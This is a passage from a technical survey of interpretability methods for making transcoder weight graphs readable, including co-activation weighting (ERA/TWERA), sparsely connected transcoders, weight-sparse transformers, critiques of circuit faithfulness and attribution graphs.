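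There is indirect evidence from a vision model that a sparser network is not automatically easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports the results of pruning an image classifier. At 70 and 90 percent sparsity, the circuits found in it had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than in the original, roughly what thinning the whole network evenly would produce. The circuits did not take up a smaller share of the surviving weights. Those weights fell into clearer modules, but the network's features became worse at distinguishing between classes of images. This pruning removed the network's own parameters, whereas removing virtual weights only changes a description of the network.

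The basis in the one-layer model also has known faults. Some transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the researchers think the four attention heads probably do too. Better features might make some weights easier to interpret, but they would not remove the weight from "IN" to "utions", because tokens and logits are already the natural units at the model's input and output. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in methods that split up a model's parameters instead of its activations, since the resulting parts still pass information through the residual stream.

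The percentages are harder to generalize to other models because they come from one small network, trained once and stopped before its loss had leveled off. In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, further training changed the pattern of interference considerably, so a longer run might have produced different shares of helpful and harmful weights. Retraining the network from another random seed would be a simple way to check individual cases, since an accidental weight such as the one to "utions" would probably not reappear.

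Even in large models, effectiveness takes little compute to measure for weights that lead directly into logits, but Turner and colleagues say that neither score scales well to the other families of weights in the largest models. A two-layer network would be a modest next step, and it is the smallest network in which researchers could measure the effect of a weight from one transcoder feature to another.

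## Ways to obtain a readable weight graph

Removing the least effective weights still left tens of millions of connections in the one-layer model, and the scores take too much computation for most weights in the largest models. Several other methods give smaller graphs, and they differ mainly in how they treat a weight between two features that never co-activate. Some omit it from the graph or multiply it by zero, while others train a dictionary or a model that has few such weights.

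### Two-digit addition

Ameisen and colleagues built their most readable global graph from 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of these prompts, which left 2,931 features in 18L. If these are spread evenly over the layers, about 4 million pairs have a source in an earlier layer than the target, compared with 47 trillion in the largest dictionary.

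Because the prompts cover the whole domain, the researchers could plot each feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for final digits appears as a regular lattice. Most edges made sense given these plots. They connect features that detect one of the numbers to lookup features such as "6 + 9", and lookup features to features for the sum.

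The lookup features are there because a feature that reads the two numbers separately cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step without also responding to a sum of 4 or 6. Its pre-activation is a sum of one term for each number, so its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too.

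The restriction works partly because it leaves fewer chances for accidental overlap. In the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions, a target had ten intended inputs with weights between 0.125 and 0.15, along with about 60 accidental weights of at least 0.125. If only 2,931 of the million sources remain, including the ten intended ones, the expected number of these accidental weights falls to about 0.2. The grids also describe each feature exactly within the domain, so some of the improvement may come from better descriptions rather than less interference.

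The graph still includes some unused weights. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 and one for sums ending in 6 may never be active together, but each is active on enough prompts to be included. The graph also includes any weight between them, so a researcher can see if one inhibits the other. However, if a feature never activates on addition prompts because it is always inhibited, the graph leaves it out.

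The method does not extend to the whole model, because no short list of prompts covers ordinary text. Widening the domain brings the interference back, since ten times as many features have a hundred times as many pairs. Studying one domain at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because dividing 10 million features into about 3,400 groups of this size would leave out every pair that spans two groups, which is 99.97 percent of all pairs.

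### Weighting by co-activation

To filter the whole dictionary, Ameisen and colleagues rank connections by expected attribution and target-weighted attribution, two of the scores in the toy-model tests. They call them ERA (expected residual attribution) and TWERA (the target-weighted version). For a virtual weight $V_{st}$ between features with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$, the formulas are

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

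If the two features are never active together, at least one of $a_s$ and $a_t$ is zero on every token, so both averages are zero. The weight then becomes zero, whatever the value of $V_{st}$.

The researchers preferred TWERA because a feature's weak activations often reflect something other than its main concept. TWERA removed many unrelated entries from the "Say a game name" list. It also takes little compute, because only features that are active together change the averages in the numerator. With 88 active features, that is fewer than 4,000 pairs per token. Ignoring inactive targets reduces the computation but also makes the method miss inhibition.

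TWERA can also give a high rank to connections with very small weights. Suppose one source has a weight of 0.01 to a target and an activation of 20 whenever the target is active, which gives a TWERA of 0.2. A second source has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 2, but only on tokens that account for 5 percent of the target's total activation. Its TWERA is 0.05, so it ranks below the first source even though its weight is 50 times larger. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small weights with strong TWERA values, and concluded that the measure does much more than remove large interference weights. Two features can be active together because they have a common cause, and a tiny direct weight is then enough to rank the pair near the top. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the result depends on the dataset used to compute the statistics, which makes TWERA less reliable for reading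 the weights themselves.

A test on vision models suggests that the combination is still better than either ingredient. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* multiplies each virtual weight by the fraction of cases in which both features are active, a simpler formula than ERA. For each of 50 randomly chosen classes of images, the researchers used the resulting graph to pick the ten most important concepts, fixed those concepts at their average activation, and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated this with concepts chosen in other ways:

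| Model | Unchanged | Weight × co-activation | Raw weight | Co-activation alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The combined score found the most important concepts in all three models. The differences are large for CLIP and the supervised model, but for DINO the combined score beat raw weights by only five points. That is smaller than the six-point improvement in CLIP from removing random concepts. The test also removes whole concepts, with everything they affect, so it does not show that the individual edges are right. For language models, Arora and colleagues offer only the toy-model comparison, where ERA and TWERA both did much worse than a learned ranking.

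### Training a dictionary with few connections

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried to train the unwanted connections away instead of filtering them afterwards. The method works as follows:

1. Each layer of the model gets a CLT for its MLP and a sparse autoencoder for its attention output. Their read and write directions give the virtual weights, including those that pass through attention. The attention patterns still come from the original model.
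2. Each virtual weight has a mask, a 0 or 1 that multiplies it. The mask depends on a trainable number between 0 and 1, and is 1 if that number exceeds 0.5.
3. The dictionaries process each batch of text twice. In the ordinary pass, features read the model's real activations. In the sparse pass, a feature receives input only from earlier features whose mask is 1, and from the activations at the model's first layer.
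4. Training reduces the reconstruction error of both passes, keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one, and penalises every connection that remains.

A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of the underlying number instead. The resulting graph is global because it has the same connections for every input.

If an unused weight never changes its target's activation, removing it does not increase the error, so the penalty drives its mask to 0. A useful inhibitory weight should survive, because without it the target would become active at the wrong time. Drori makes this argument but gives no example. Keeping the inhibitory weight may be difficult in practice, because the target's activation has zero slope while the target is off, and nothing counteracts the penalty until the mask switches to 0 and the target becomes active. The mask could then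 switch back and forth.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model, using dictionaries of 4,096 features with 16 active per token. Allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, but the error stayed high. Many features never became active, a problem that also affected ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison.

In a run with a median of about 100 connections per live feature, many connections looked sensible. For example, Drori traced a feature for biographies, especially passages about education, back to features for words like "university" and "faculty". Other connections made no sense, such as a strong input to a feature for tokens that follow a "y" from a feature for tokens that follow words like "digital" and "visual".

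Another feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 inputs, most of which respond to "of" in different contexts. Masking cannot merge these inputs, so it does not solve feature splitting. Drori doubted that the graph gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but had not compared the two.

The method also needs a mask for every pair of features. That is roughly a billion masks for Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, and 47 trillion for the largest 18L dictionary. Drori suggests first training without masks, then using co-activation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature. This would reduce the 18L total to about 10 billion, but it would discard inhibitory weights between features that never activate together, without ever training masks for them.

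### Training a model with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the language model itself sparse. They trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

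These models need no transcoder, because the nodes of the graph are individual neurons, attention channels and entries of the residual stream, and the edges are the model's own parameters. Suppose a neuron writes to 4 of the 2,000 entries in the stream, and a later neuron reads from 4. If those entries are chosen at random, the two neurons share at least one only about 0.8 percent of the time. Otherwise, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero, which would almost never happen in a dense model.

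To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do the task when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

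The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and uses only 9 of its main components' 41 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. With so few edges to check, a researcher might find this circuit from the weights alone. The six channels of a circuit that counts nested lists have 283 edges, and the simplified description leaves out components with another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

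A small circuit does not show that each remaining weight has a simple role across ordinary text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual MLP weights have such roles in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to predict when each weight matters, for example when the token is "import" or "from".

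To score a function, the researchers restored the weight only on tokens where the function was true. This had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, while restoring the weight on the other tokens could undo at most 25 percent. The function also had to be false on at least half of the tokens and keep working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15% |
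| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

In one neuron that responds to numbers, nine input weights remained, and several were specific to numbers with one, two or three digits. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the test. Some of them may have roles that a function of a few nearby tokens can't express. A function that passes the test also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. The comparison with dense models used their raw parameters, so it does not show whether a sparse model is easier to read than the virtual weights of a transcoder.

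Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to the extra computation that both sparse models and sparse dictionaries require. Their paper, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposes decomposing a trained model's weights instead.

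A sparse model also does not directly explain any existing dense one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations to and from those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest using such pairs of models to study interference weights, but have not yet done so.

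### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) questioned whether the small circuits show what a sparse model does. He trained two-layer models on simple stories, including two models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later used, and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the circuit search keeps whichever nodes give a low error on the task, so it can select nodes that the full model uses differently.

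In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same sentence about a girl. The task is nonsense, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes.

Circuits for sensible tasks could also work differently from the full model. To choose the pronoun, the full model attends from the end of the sentence to the name. One circuit for this task attended equally to every token, and worked only because the nodes it kept respond almost only to names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, which it does not do in the full model.

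The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for the search, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could choose the pronoun either by matching the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second's. The model with 3,072 dimensions was right on 89 percent of these sentences and on 81 percent of those where both people were of the same sex, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low error. Many of these found only the rule based on the second name, and their circuits almost always failed when both people were of the same sex.

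Drori concludes that the flaw is in the search, not in sparse training. His version also set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, but he later thought it might have made them less faithful. In a reply to the post, a researcher who works on decomposing models' parameters suggests that such searches can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. He proposes a stricter test, in which a faithful circuit should still work after an adversary restores whichever removed nodes do the most damage.

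The same problem could affect any method that learns which connections to keep by minimising a loss, including the masks in Drori's own transcoders and the rankings of Arora and colleagues. A pruned graph with a low loss may still describe a different computation from the model's.

### One prompt at a time

Attribution graphs avoid unused weights because they include only features that are active on the prompt. An active source has no edge to a target that is off. A short prompt can still produce millions of edges before pruning. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the influence on the remaining nodes the pruned graph still explained. The score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.58 for one with 27.

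These graphs predict the effects of experiments fairly well. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the circuits he criticised, because pruning an attribution graph does not directly minimise the model's error, but he says someone should check this.

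An accidental weight still appears in the graph if both of its features are active, because it contributes to the target's input. The graph also covers only one prompt. Averaging the direct edges over many prompts gives essentially ERA, so a global graph built this way is weighted by co-activation and has the same problems.

| Method | Unused weights | Inhibition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the domain | Gone if either feature is outside the domain | Visible if both features are active somewhere in the domain | Covers only a narrow set of inputs |
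| Weighting by co-activation | Exactly zero | Lost if the target is always off when the source is active | One pass through a large dataset, on which the ranking then depends |
| Sparsely connected CLT | Masked during training | Can survive in principle, but nobody has shown an example | Two passes per training step, and a mask for every pair of features |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Most possible connections are exactly zero | Negative weights remain in the model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of a dense model |
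| Attribution graph | No edge, because at least one feature is absent | Visible only if the target stays active, or by comparing prompts | Training a CLT, then a new graph for every prompt |
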